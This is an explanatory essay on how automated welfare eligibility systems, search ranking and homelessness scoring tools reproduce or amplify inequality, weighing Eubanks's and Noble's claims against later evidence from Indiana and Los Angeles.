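# Automated systems and existing inequality: the accounts of Virginia Eubanks and Safiya Noble, and what later evidence shows

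## What do Eubanks and Noble claim?

In early 2018 two American scholars published books arguing that automated systems deepen existing inequality. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, wrote *Automating Inequality* about software in public services for poor people: welfare offices in Indiana, housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, and child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Safiya Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, examined the results Google's search engine returned about Black women and girls. Both attribute the harm less to faulty code than to older problems that the software continued, which were a punitive welfare system in Eubanks's account and a long tradition of racist and sexist imagery in Noble's. Both also argue that the public wrongly saw the software's output as neutral.

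### What the software does

An eligibility system handles applications for means-tested benefits, public aid that goes only to people whose income and assets fall below a limit. In the United States, these benefits include Medicaid (health insurance), SNAP (food assistance) and TANF (cash for families with children). The software checks the applicant's stated income and other details against records, applies the programme's rules, and either sets a payment or rejects the application. It repeats much of this at recertification, when people already receiving a benefit must periodically prove that they still qualify.

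A refusal at either stage may have nothing to do with need. Administrative burden is the time, paperwork, knowledge and stress involved in getting or keeping a benefit. Eubanks opens her book with an example from her own life, involving private insurance. Four men attacked her partner in October 2015, days after she had started a new job and changed insurers. The insurer's computer showed no start date for the policy, and the company refused more than $62,000 in charges for surgery. Eubanks suspected that a fraud-detection algorithm had flagged the family, but admits that she will never know. In the book's introduction, which the Milwaukee Independent reprinted, she writes that correcting the consequences took a year, and that she managed it with flexible working hours, an employer who intervened and $15,000 raised by friends. Many claimants have no such help. In *How Algorithms Worsen Inequality*,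 an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Eubanks said that most people who are told they are ineligible for a benefit never try again, though she supported this with one woman's story and no figure.

An eligibility system applies rules, while a risk score is a prediction, a number computed from records about a person that ranks how likely some outcome is, such as fraud or a child's removal from home. Analysts find which facts in years of past records tended to go with the outcome and give each fact a weight, which is then used to score new cases. Nobody can measure child abuse directly across a whole county, so the designers of Allegheny County's score predicted events that agencies do record, such as repeated calls to a hotline. A proxy is a recorded quantity that analysts use in place of one they cannot measure. Eubanks argues, and the law professor Rebecca Tushnet repeats in a review for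 Jotwell, that such a model predicts what neighbours, agencies and courts will do, and so reproduces any prejudice in their past decisions. "Proxy" can also mean a recorded fact that stands in for a protected trait, as a home address can stand in for race in a segregated city.

Risk scores can flag people they shouldn't and miss people they should flag. Speaking at Harvard Law School, Eubanks recalled that poor families feared the Allegheny score would flag parents who had done nothing wrong, while call screeners feared it would miss children in danger. A system's false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom it flags.

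Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, based their method of ranking web pages on the way scholars count citations. A page scores higher when more pages link to it, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. The score, called PageRank, is roughly the probability that someone clicking links at random would be on that page at any given moment. Google combines PageRank with many other signals to order search results.

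Researchers distinguish allocative harm from representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity, or imposes a sanction, as when someone's Medicaid coverage is wrongly cancelled. Representational harm occurs when a system, such as a search engine, depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Eubanks writes mostly about allocative harm and Noble mostly about representational harm.

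### Eubanks and the digital poorhouse

Eubanks came to the subject by working with poor and working-class adults at a YWCA in Troy, New York. In *The High-Tech Poorhouse* (Adler-Bell, 2018), she explains that they told her they met computers all the time, in the welfare office, the criminal justice system and low-paid jobs. One young mother, whom she calls Dorothy Allen, said that her caseworker used her electronic benefit card to track what she bought. The usual worry about technology and poverty in the 1990s was instead the "digital divide", the fear that poor people lacked access to computers.

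Eubanks conducted 105 interviews over three years for the book. In each place she started with organisations close to the families, then spoke to caseworkers, administrators, designers and police officers. She also observed family court and a child-abuse hotline, and requested public records. She arranged the cases from least to most difficult, starting with Indiana, where she expected few readers to defend the system, and ending with Allegheny County, where officials had published their methods and consulted the public. She still told Adler-Bell that Allegheny's score was one of the most dangerous things she had ever seen.

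In an interview, a person who has lost Medicaid can explain how it happened in detail that no administrator has. But Eubanks chose her three places to illustrate a development, and she reached families through groups that work with people in trouble. We therefore cannot learn from her interviews how common bad outcomes were, or how the same people would have fared with a caseworker and a paper file. Eubanks also gives figures on errors and refusals, as Russell-Prywata points out in *Book Review*, and these are better evidence than the interviews on those two questions.

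Eubanks begins her historical argument with the county poorhouse. Boston built one in 1662, but confinement became the main American way of dealing with poverty only in the 1820s, after the depression of 1819 had put half a million people out of work. Macmillan's *From Poorhouse to Database*, the opening of her first chapter, gives a central place to Josiah Quincy III, whom Massachusetts appointed to report on "pauperism", meaning dependence on public aid. In 1821 Quincy divided paupers into the "impotent", who could not work because of age, infancy or sickness, and the "able", who in his view were shirking. Because aid given to people at home did not distinguish between the two groups, he proposed helping only those who would enter an institution. The poorhouse was therefore a harsh test of who deserved aid as well as a shelter. New York built 55 poorhouses within about a decade. At the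 one in Troy, investigators found in 1857 that the keepers had shut mentally ill inmates in cells of 4½ by 7 feet for as long as six months.

From the 1870s, "scientific charity" reformers tried to replace indiscriminate giving with investigation. Schlabach describes how this worked in *Rationality & Welfare*, a separate history of the period. The first American charity organisation society opened in Buffalo in 1877, and a decade later 52 cities had one. In the ideal version of such a society, clerks kept a central file on everyone in the city who applied for help, so that nobody could collect twice. Well-to-do volunteers known as "friendly visitors" called on the applicants and reported to a district committee, which decided each case. In 1886 a committee of the national charities conference judged 9 percent of applicants worthy of permanent relief, 25 percent worthy of temporary relief,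 40 percent in need of work instead, and 26 percent unworthy of any relief.

The charity reformers' methods clearly resemble a shared database and a score. Eubanks also ties their movement to eugenics, and calls the family trees that the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor compiled the first American "big data" set. Schlabach thinks later critics can be too harsh on the reformers, since many of them blamed poverty on unemployment, overcrowding and disease as well as character. For Schlabach, the worst defect of their categories was the lack of objective criteria, which left each applicant to a committee's discretion. This is a problem for Eubanks, because advocates of modern scoring promise fixed criteria that are the same for everyone. Her reply, in an interview with CityLab (2018), is that the tools she studied move bias without removing it. Caseworkers lose some discretion to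 the people who choose the data and the proxies, whom fewer outsiders can watch.

In the New York State Archives, Eubanks found evidence that welfare offices adopted computers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, not in the 1980s or 1990s as she had expected. This was when a national welfare-rights movement was winning cases in the Supreme Court. Its victories gave claimants due process and stopped caseworkers from raiding women's homes for evidence of a man living there. The welfare rolls grew fast. Around 1973, almost half of Americans below the poverty line received some cash aid; a decade later the share was 30 percent, and by 2018 it was under 10 percent. Eubanks calls the new technology a backlash. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show how much of the fall the computers caused. Politicians tightened the rules over the same decades, and the 1996 welfare law, with its time limits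 and work requirements, would have removed many families from the rolls even without computers.

Eubanks uses the term "digital poorhouse" for the databases, scores and eligibility systems that, she says, manage and contain poor people as the poorhouse once did. In her account, these systems are used to deter people from claiming aid, police how they work, spend and raise children, try to predict what they will do, and punish those who fail to comply. In EdSurge's *Why One Professor Says We Are Automating Inequality* (2018), she blames these effects on American attitudes to poverty and grants that the same tools could lower barriers to aid and speed up decisions. In a passage that a reviewer for Inside Higher Ed quotes, she also notes that the county poorhouse kept discarded workers out of sight but close by, in case employers needed them again, whereas the digital poorhouse is a response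 to the professional middle class's fear of falling.

### Noble and the search engine as advertising business

Noble worked for twelve years in marketing and advertising, much of it helping companies sell to Black and Latino customers, before earning a doctorate in library and information science. In the book's first chapter, *A Society, Searching* (2018), she recounts searching for "black girls" in 2009 and 2011 and getting pornography. Her evidence is what she calls a handful of illustrative searches from 2009 to 2015. She interprets them from a Black feminist standpoint, in light of the history of how American media have depicted Black women. She did not sample queries or measure how often degrading results appeared, and she warned that the book would be a historical study by the time it reached readers.

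Noble argues that Google is an advertising platform, with different purposes from a library's, but that people treat it as a public resource. According to a survey she cites, 83 percent of American search users used Google in 2012, and most people surveyed could not tell paid results from unpaid ones. In an appendix to the paper that introduced Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students, wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Ranking pages by counting links has a further weakness. A scholar's citations normally pass through peer review, but anyone can link to anything, and search engine optimisation firms work to push their clients' pages up the results.

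Noble points to research showing that libraries also misrepresented women, Black people, Asian Americans, Jewish people and Roma, through the Library of Congress subject headings and the Dewey Decimal System. So her contrast is best read as one of purpose, between a company that earns its money from advertisers and a profession that is supposed to serve the public.

Noble rejects the objection that results simply mirror what people look for, pointing out that she got pornographic results without typing the word "porn". This argument is weaker than it looks. If pornographers publish and link to more pages containing a phrase than anybody else does, a ranking by links will put their pages first even for the phrase alone, without any help from advertising. Her example of France and Germany is stronger. The law there forbids the sale of Nazi material, and Google filtered its results to comply.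 The company can change a ranking when it has to, so leaving one alone is also a choice. Noble calls the general condition "algorithmic oppression", by which she means that racism and sexism are built into how automated information systems work, above all commercial search engines, and that bad results are more than occasional glitches.

Eubanks writes mainly about class and the state, while Noble writes mainly about race, gender and a private company. A welfare claimant cannot take her application to a rival office, though she has a legal right to appeal. Someone searching the web can try another search engine, but the girls described in the results are harmed by how the results depict them, whether or not they search themselves. The two subjects also overlap, since Eubanks thinks race has shaped American welfare policy from the start, and Noble thinks stereotypes in search results persist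 partly because they make money.

### Reproducing, amplifying and scale

A system reproduces a disparity if it leaves it unchanged, and amplifies it if it makes it larger than it was without the system. Suppose caseworkers refuse 10 percent of white applicants and 15 percent of equally needy Black applicants. New software reproduces the disparity if it refuses the same percentages, and amplifies it if it refuses 10 and 20 percent. If it refuses 20 and 30 percent, the answer depends on how the disparity is measured, because Black applicants are still refused at one and a half times the white rate, but the gap has doubled from 5 percentage points to 10. Only people with little money apply for means-tested benefits, so a rise in wrongful refusals also widens the gap between poor and better-off Americans, even if it affects every racial group equally.

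The two claims also need different evidence. To show that a disparity has persisted, it may be enough to compare groups under the system and check the result against what is known of the older disparity. To show that the software has amplified the disparity, researchers must estimate what would have happened to the same people without it. They can base that estimate on earlier years, on places that adopted the software at different times, or on a randomised trial. Eubanks has before-and-after figures for Indiana, but neither she nor Noble offers a comparison of this sort for their other cases.

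Eubanks and Noble nevertheless claim at times that these systems amplify inequality. Eubanks told CityLab that the systems act like "intensifiers or amplifiers", but in the same interview she called them "more evolution than revolution", which could equally describe systems that only reproduce existing inequality. Noble mostly describes old media stereotypes reappearing online, but she also writes that big data can exacerbate existing social relations. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who praised Eubanks's research, noticed a gap in the evidence for amplification in a review for SIAM News (2018). He did not think her three cases proved that computerisation had deprived the poor of services, housing or goods. Indiana's failure looked to him almost entirely organisational, and the Los Angeles system seemed better than what came before. He still doubted that such tools did enough good to outweigh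 the loss of privacy, the greater risk of arrest and the alienation that Eubanks had documented.

A system could amplify existing inequality rather than only reproduce it through a feedback loop, in which its decisions create the data used for its later decisions. Eubanks described such a cycle to Knowledge at Wharton, in which a high score brings a family more surveillance, surveillance produces more data, and the data raise the score. Search could work similarly if people click on the top results and pages with more clicks rank higher. But some loops level off after a few rounds, so finding a loop does not prove that a disparity has grown.

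The remaining claim is about scale. Eubanks expects the digital poorhouse to reach further than anything before it, and predicts that systems first designed for the poor will eventually be used on everyone. In Russell-Prywata's account, the argument is also about speed and concealment. A biased caseworker affects one caseload, while a biased rule in a state's software affects every claimant in the state, so a single mistake can hurt far more people. This does not necessarily make the average claimant worse off, since a thousand caseworkers may make just as many mistakes between them. But caseworkers' mistakes differ, so a family that one of them turns away may do better with the next, whereas software gives the same wrong answer every time. On the other hand, officials who find a faulty rule can correct it for everyone at once, which they cannot do with the habits of a thousand people.

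## What happened when Indiana automated its welfare offices?

In 2006 Mitch Daniels, Indiana's Republican governor, announced that he would modernise the state's welfare system. Daniels had already handed toll roads and prison meals to private companies, and he described the welfare offices as wasteful, prone to error and fraud, and bad at serving their clients. Officials particularly distrusted personal ties between caseworkers and claimants. One caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in cash aid and food stamps (now called SNAP). But *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) found that Indiana's food stamp error rates in the 2007 fiscal year were only slightly above the national average and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

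Late in 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM, which led a group of companies including Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), an outsourcing firm. Eubanks, writing in The Nation, put the contract at $1.16 billion, while Wu and Meyer put it at $1.3 billion. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres. The state kept control of policy and final eligibility decisions. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana* that claimants would benefit from being able to apply online or by phone, and that the opposition came mainly from public-sector unions.

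Two other states had already tried something similar. Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004 and relied on more than 3,000 community organisations to give applicants access to a computer. The Nation reported that the state then refused many applications for "failure to cooperate", usually because of trouble with phone interviews or faxed documents. Texas hired the consulting firm Accenture, but cancelled the contract in 2007 after a trial in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases. Indiana's first counties switched over in October 2007.

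### How an application worked

Under the old system, each family had a caseworker in the county office, who met them in person and guided them through the whole application. IBM's system broke the work into tasks and placed them in a computerised queue for whichever employee was free. Nobody was responsible for a family's case from start to finish, and claimants spoke to a different person each time they phoned.

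Applicants first filled in a form online or gave the information to a call centre, listing everyone in the household with their income and expenses. They then had to send proof of their identity, earnings and any deductions they claimed. Because the system was supposed to be paperless, people already receiving benefits also had to resubmit documents that their local office held only on paper. Many faxed them. In *caseworkers vs computers* (2013), an early account of the project, Eubanks wrote that papers were routinely lost or damaged in faxing and scanning. In December 2007, about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed. By early 2009, nearly 283,000 documents had been lost, according to figures that Wu and Meyer take from Eubanks's book.

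The call centre then gave the applicant a two-hour slot for a phone interview, but the call could come hours or even days late. If she wasn't there to answer it, staff recorded her as uncooperative and refused the application. A single missing document could have the same result, no matter who had lost it. The refusal letter gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason without identifying the mistake, so she often could not tell what to correct. Some call-centre workers were so far behind that they recommended refusals just to make their performance look timely. They told the applicant to appeal or apply again, and either could take months.

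Much of this description comes from Eubanks's interviews and from the complaint Indiana later filed against IBM, and neither is a neutral source about the company. But the two sources agree on the main failures, even though Eubanks also criticized the state.

The best-known case is Omega Young's. Eubanks said in a radio interview, NPR's *Automating Inequality* (2018), that Young received a letter in the autumn of 2008 telling her to recertify for Medicaid. Young had ovarian cancer, and rang her local office to say she was in hospital and could not make the appointment. The state cut off her benefits anyway, for "failure to cooperate". She could no longer afford her medication or rent, and she lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day. Indiana's complaint against IBM included a case that closely matches hers.

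Eubanks's book also describes Sophie Stipes, a girl with cerebral palsy whose medical care cost more than $6,000 a month. She lost her Medicaid over paperwork that nobody had told her parents about. Officials dealt with the case only after her family protested at the governor's office and appeared on television, which most claimants cannot arrange.

### What Eubanks counted

Eubanks reports that Indiana refused more than a million applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash aid between 2006 and 2008, 54 percent more than in the previous three years. A summary by the Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms, mistakenly describes this rise as a 54 percent decrease. Macmillan's page for *Automating Inequality* attributes all the refusals to the new computer system. That cannot be right, because no county used the system until October 2007, 21 months into the 36-month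 period, and 33 of the 92 counties never switched to it.

The figure also counts applications, so a person refused three times is counted three times. In her 2013 account, Eubanks wrote that the recession, wider federal eligibility for food stamps and the Midwestern floods of 2008 together more than doubled applications. Refusals would have risen sharply even if caseworkers had kept refusing the same share of applications. The 54 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of automation's effect.

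Her figures on errors are more informative. According to Davis's review of the book, the old system wrongly awarded benefits at a rate of 4.4 percent and wrongly denied them at a rate of 1.5 percent. The combined rate of 5.9 percent had risen to 19.4 percent by 2008, and most of the increase was in wrongful denials. Having more applicants in a recession doesn't in itself raise the error rate, but it can overwhelm the staff, as Eubanks pointed out, and an old-style office might also have made more mistakes under the same pressure. To separate the effect of automation from that of the recession, someone had to compare the automated counties with others that went through the same recession without IBM.

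### The natural experiment

IBM's failure made that comparison possible. The company had planned to automate the whole state in stages, leaving the most populous counties until later. It began with 12 fairly rural counties in October 2007, then added 27 in March 2008 and 20 more that May, including those containing Fort Wayne and Evansville. The state halted the rollout in January 2009 because the system was performing badly. By then, 59 counties with 48 percent of the state's caseload had switched. Indiana ended the contract that December and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, where claimants could again see a caseworker.

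Wu and Meyer used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how enrolment changed in the automated counties and subtracted the change over the same months in counties that kept the old system. Suppose food stamp enrolment had risen by 5 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second. A simple before-and-after comparison would show growth, but the automated counties would have fallen about 15 points behind. In simplified form, their equation is:

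log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + population controls + error

The county effect absorbs lasting differences between counties, such as long-standing poverty. The month effect absorbs statewide changes in a given month, including those caused by the recession. "Automated" equals 1 once a county has switched and 0 otherwise, so β estimates the proportional change in enrolment that automation caused. This estimate is valid only if enrolment in the two groups of counties would have followed parallel trends without IBM's system.

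Wu and Meyer linked administrative records on nearly 3 million recipients of the three programmes to federal tax records. The combined data were unusually good, showing when each person joined or left a programme and what their household had earned before automation began.

| Programme | Usual time between recertifications | Enrolment after one year | Average over three years | Six years after rollout |
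|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps (SNAP) | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 10% lower | 3% lower, within the range of chance |
| Cash aid (TANF) | 6 months | 24% lower | 19% lower | No difference |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% lower | 3% lower | 2% lower |

In September 2007 the automated counties had about 251,000 people on food stamps, 36,000 on cash aid and 352,000 on Medicaid. The percentage falls after one year therefore amount to roughly 38,000 fewer people on food stamps, 9,000 fewer on cash aid and 14,000 fewer on Medicaid, though some people will be counted in more than one group. These figures are far smaller than a million refusals, but they are estimates of how many fewer people had help because of the new system.

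The evidence for parallel paths is strong. Food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years before the rollout, and unemployment followed similar trends in both during the recession. The results hardly changed when Wu and Meyer left out the 26 counties worst hit by flooding, or added counties across the border in neighbouring states. They also found almost no effect on enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not run and which mainly serve older people. Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2 to 3 percent, although IBM did not run that programme either. Wu and Meyer suggest this happened because claimants no longer had a caseworker to tell them about it.

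The losses probably differed between programmes because some required people to prove their eligibility more often. Cash aid recipients had to recertify every six months and report every change in income in between, whereas Medicaid recipients usually recertified once a year. To test whether the difference arose instead because people on cash aid were poorer and coped less well with any paperwork, Wu and Meyer followed 31,500 people who were receiving all three benefits in September 2007. Over three years, cash aid fell by about 10 percent in this group, food stamps by 4.5 percent and Medicaid by less than 1 percent. Because the same people lost one benefit much faster than another, most of the difference must come from the programmes' demands.

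Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower four years after the state had scrapped the system. This would fit Eubanks's remark that people who are told they are ineligible rarely try again, but it is among the study's less certain results. IBM switched whole regions at once, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for the possibility that chance events affected counties in the same region similarly, they could no longer distinguish the Medicaid effect from chance. The falls in food stamps and cash aid over the first three years remained statistically significant, though only at a lenient threshold. The gap in cash aid eventually closed, probably because time limits would have removed most of the families on the rolls in 2007 within a few years anyway.

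### Who lost benefits

Automation reduced enrolment because fewer people joined and more left. The monthly rate of entry fell by 6 percent for food stamps, 7 percent for Medicaid and 16 percent for cash aid. Before the rollout, 5.9 percent of food stamp recipients in these counties left the programme each month, and automation raised that rate by about 0.7 percentage points. For Medicaid, the rise in exits was too small to distinguish from zero.

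The people who left were needier than those who would normally leave. Their past incomes were 7.9 percent lower and their benefits per person 3.6 percent higher than those of people leaving food stamps in the other counties, and their households were 5 percent more likely to include someone disabled. This is the pattern one would expect if Eubanks's argument is right.

The reverse happened at first application. People who got onto food stamps in the automated counties had past incomes 8.9 percent lower than new recipients elsewhere, and more of their households included a disabled person. So the applicants who gave up or failed were, on average, less needy than those who succeeded. At both stages, results for cash aid and Medicaid were mostly in the same direction as those for food stamps, but noisier.

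Wu and Meyer think that administrative burden drives away both the least needy and the most needy people. Someone with a part-time job who qualifies for a small payment may decide that the forms aren't worth the trouble, while someone who is seriously ill may be unable to complete them. New applicants include more people of the first kind, and long-term recipients facing recertification include more of the second. The two effects partly cancel out. The recipients who remained on food stamps were slightly needier on average than before, so an analyst who looked only at the average could have concluded that automation had directed aid better.

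This result gives the system's defenders some support. Overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people the system kept out were probably ineligible, as the state had intended. But "less needy" is relative, since the average person joining food stamps in these counties before automation had a household income of about $25,000 a year, adjusted to a family of four. The state was also removing some of its poorest and most disabled recipients at recertification. The study measures enrolment, so it cannot show how many of them were still eligible or what happened to them afterwards.

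Counties with above-median poverty rates also lost more. Over three years, their falls were larger than those elsewhere by about 8 percentage points for food stamps, 14 for cash aid and 2 for Medicaid, though the Medicaid difference could have been chance. But counties with high unemployment lost less, which Wu and Meyer tentatively attribute to how much income their residents had to document.

These results support the claim that the Indiana system amplified inequality between poor people and everyone else, which Eubanks's own figures could only suggest. They are much less informative about race. The automated counties were about 93 percent white, and Wu and Meyer excluded Indianapolis and Lake County, near Chicago, from the comparison because they were so unlike the rest. The non-white share of people leaving food stamps rose by 0.6 percentage points from about 17 percent. Counties with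 larger non-white populations did not have clearly larger falls in enrolment.

Wu (2021) gave the same falls of 15, 24 and 4 percent in the abstract of an earlier version. In late November 2026, American Economic Journal: Economic Policy still listed the paper in *Forthcoming Articles* as accepted but unpublished, so there is no final version yet to compare.

### The lawsuits

Indiana and IBM sued each other in May 2010. The state wanted damages for the failed system, and IBM wanted money it said it was owed for equipment and for the early end of the contract. After a six-week trial, Judge David Dreyer ruled for IBM in 2012 and awarded it about $52 million. He found that the company's failures did not amount to a material breach, one serious enough to defeat the purpose of the contract. He also wrote that neither side deserved to win, and blamed both government policy and corporate ambition.

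The Indiana Court of Appeals reversed the main finding in 2014. It held that getting benefits to poor people on time was central to the contract and that IBM had failed to do so. The Indiana Supreme Court agreed in 2016 that IBM had committed a material breach, and sent the case back for a judge to set the damages. In 2017 a new trial judge, Heather Welch, awarded the state $128 million. The state still owed IBM $49.5 million, mostly in fees for subcontracts the state had taken over, so IBM had to pay about $78 million. The state supreme court upheld that result in June 2019, nine years after the first filings. Claimants who had lost benefits received nothing from the case.

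Claimants had also sued the welfare agency, in *Perdue v. Gargano*. Sheila Perdue, who was deaf and had other disabilities, had struggled to apply under the new system. She and other claimants challenged the refusals for "failure to cooperate". In March 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the agency's refusal letters violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state, because they did not explain what applicants had failed to provide. Without that explanation, applicants had no proper basis for deciding whether to appeal or for preparing an appeal.

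The claimants won only part of their case. The court let the agency keep denying benefits to people who failed to cooperate, without first having to prove that the failure was deliberate. It also held that Perdue was entitled to reasonable help with her disabilities, but not necessarily to a caseworker. Indiana could therefore run its welfare system without assigning a caseworker to each family, as long as its letters told people what was missing.

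## Did scoring homeless people in Los Angeles change who was housed?

Los Angeles has far too little subsidised housing, and nobody there has a legal right to it, as people in Indiana who met the rules for Medicaid had to that programme. When Eubanks's book came out, about 58,000 people in Los Angeles were homeless, three-quarters of them without any shelter. From 2013, officials used a questionnaire to help decide who would get the available homes.

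Most American homeless services used to work on a first-come, first-served basis or run something like a lottery, Vox (2024) reports. In 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told regions receiving its homelessness funds to adopt coordinated entry, in which agencies assess homeless people in the same way, place them on a common list and refer them to housing from it. Organisations in Los Angeles tested coordinated entry in 2013 on Skid Row, a downtown district where many homeless people live. Eubanks writes in American Scientist's *High-Tech Homelessness* that the organisations pledged to house 100 of the most vulnerable people there in 100 days. By 2014 coordinated entry covered the whole county.

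### How answers became a score

The questionnaire was the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. The consulting firm OrgCode and the organisation Community Solutions released it for free in 2013. By 2015 it was in use in at least 39 states, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022).

A case manager read the survey questions aloud and recorded the answers. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) describes 16 components, each worth one point or none, plus an extra point for adults aged 60 or over, so totals ran from 0 to 17. For the "risk of harm" component, the adult version asked whether the person had been attacked or beaten up since becoming homeless, and whether they had threatened or tried to harm themselves or anyone else in the past year. A yes to either or both earned one point.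 Other components covered physical health, mental health, substance use and use of emergency services. The score counted how many kinds of trouble a person had and took little account of how severe each one was.

According to *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023), a score of 8 or more on the Los Angeles questionnaire was meant to lead to an assessment for permanent supportive housing, which combines a subsidised home with services such as mental health care. In many parts of the country, according to the same report, people with lower scores got short-term help with rent, or nothing. The report comes from a project in which researchers from two Los Angeles universities, USC and UCLA, studied and revised the questionnaire.

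Suppose two men of 45 have each slept outdoors for two years. Both drink heavily, suffer from depression and have been beaten up. The first has known his case manager for months, tells her all of this and scores 8 points. The second is talking to a stranger, so he answers no to the questions about drinking, mental health and violence, and scores 5. Only the first man qualifies for an assessment for supportive housing.

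Suppose the second man answers as frankly as the first, but has spent much of the past year in jail. Eubanks told Knowledge at Wharton that the system counted jail as housing, which could lower a person's score. If he therefore loses one point on the length of his homelessness, he scores 7 and also falls below the cutoff.

### What Eubanks found

Eubanks objected to how much people had to reveal for a small chance of a home. The survey asked whether they had unprotected sex, carried drugs for money or had a warrant out for their arrest. The answers were available to 168 organisations, and the Los Angeles police could get some of the information through an oral request, without a warrant. Gary Boatwright, a homeless man in her book, and others felt they were being asked to incriminate themselves in return for "a slightly better lottery number for housing".

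Eubanks also described a feedback loop. People who live outdoors break the law by sleeping, storing their belongings or relieving themselves in public. The longer they wait for housing, the more likely they are to go to jail, and a jail term can then lower their score. This is plausible, but she did not measure how many people it affected.

In his SIAM News review, Davis summarised Eubanks's finding as that the system collected information from large numbers of people and housed only a handful. "A handful" would be too low for recent years. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), the joint city and county agency that ran the system, counted 27,994 placements in permanent housing in 2024 (*Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System*, 2026). But this total does not show how many people were housed because of their scores, since some people receive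 a voucher and find a home themselves.

### The case for a common list

Defenders of coordinated entry argue that a housing shortage always requires some rule for deciding who is housed first. Home For Good, the coalition that helped to set up the Los Angeles system, says in *Coordinated Entry System* that the county previously had no up-to-date, prioritised record of who was homeless. OrgCode says the VI-SPDAT was meant to replace queues, luck and the use of housing as a reward for good behaviour. Queues favour people well enough to keep their place, and rewarding good behaviour favours those with the fewest problems. According to Davis, Eubanks herself concedes that coordinated entry works better than the chaos before it.

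Eubanks replies that the housing shortage is itself a political decision, and that calling the system "triage" lets officials avoid responsibility for it. She may well be right, but her argument is about how much housing a rich city should provide. A case manager can't use it to decide who should get the next vacant flat.

Dropping the questionnaire doesn't solve the problem either. King County, which includes Seattle, stopped using the VI-SPDAT to set priorities in October 2020. It first used medical records to favour people at high risk from COVID-19, then in 2023 switched to how long people said they had been homeless. *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), from the county's homelessness authority, KCRHA, lists a lack of equity among the problems with that rule too.

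The defenders' argument shows that Los Angeles needed a rule. Whether the VI-SPDAT was a good one depends on whether it identified the people most in need.

### Did high scores identify the most vulnerable people?

A questionnaire is reliable if the same person gets about the same score from a different interviewer, or from the same interviewer a week later, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Homeless Hub (2018), a Canadian research site, noted very limited evidence that the questionnaires used in coordinated entry were reliable or valid, even though cities were already using them to allocate housing.

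The CESTTRR researchers later tested the VI-SPDAT's validity in Los Angeles. They needed a definition of vulnerability that they could check against records. Together with a board made up largely of people who had been homeless, they chose "adverse events", which included going to jail, being hospitalised, being held for psychiatric treatment and dying. They then linked people's questionnaire answers to county records to see who had later suffered such an event. The score was not much more accurate than a random guess at predicting who would.

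This is the most damaging finding about the VI-SPDAT, because the case for ranking people by need fails if the ranking is close to random. Eubanks worried that people were giving up their privacy for a poor chance of housing. Much of the information they gave now appears to have done little to identify who was in danger.

People who used the questionnaire also had doubts. In 2020 the researchers surveyed 45 service providers, and only 13 percent thought it worked "very well" for white clients, 6 percent for Black clients and 4 percent for Latino clients. More than two-thirds said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious problem. The sample was small, and fewer than half of those invited replied, but the responses fit the example of the man who would not confide in a stranger.

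### Race and the scores

C4 Innovations, a research and consulting organisation, produced the first prominent study of race and the VI-SPDAT. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) analysed data from four areas, including Multnomah County in Oregon. On average, people of colour had lower scores than white people, by more than chance would explain, and white clients were prioritised for permanent supportive housing. Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, cited the study when it voted to drop the questionnaire in March 2020 (Hennepin County, *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used*, 2020).

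The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, then obtained LAHSA's data through a public records request and analysed about 140,000 surveys of single adults and young people from 2016 to 2022. The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) describes Chantel Jones, whose score was too low for housing. She kept asking her case manager why, and he didn't know. The Los Angeles Times (2023) also published the investigation.

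The table shows the percentage of each group in the highest-priority band, which for adults began at 12 points.

| Survey | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016–2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Adults, 2021 only | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people, 2021 only | 67% | 56% | 46% |

The share of adults with high scores rose over the period, but the gap between white and Black adults was 6 percentage points in 2021, the same as over the whole period. The gaps shrank only slightly when The Markup adjusted for the year, sex, age, veteran status and part of the county. On every component, Black adults were less likely than white adults to earn a point, so no single question was responsible. The widest gap was for substance use, where 35 percent of white adults and 24 percent of Black adults earned the point.

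Such a gap doesn't by itself prove that the questionnaire was biased. White homeless people may really be more likely to use drugs, or Black people may be less willing to admit drug use to an official, perhaps because they have more reason to fear the consequences. The C4 and Markup analyses compared scores with other scores, so neither could show which explanation was right.

The CESTTRR researchers, who knew what had happened to people afterwards, found that Black and Latino clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to suffer an adverse event. If adverse events are a fair measure of need, a real difference in need cannot explain the lower scores.

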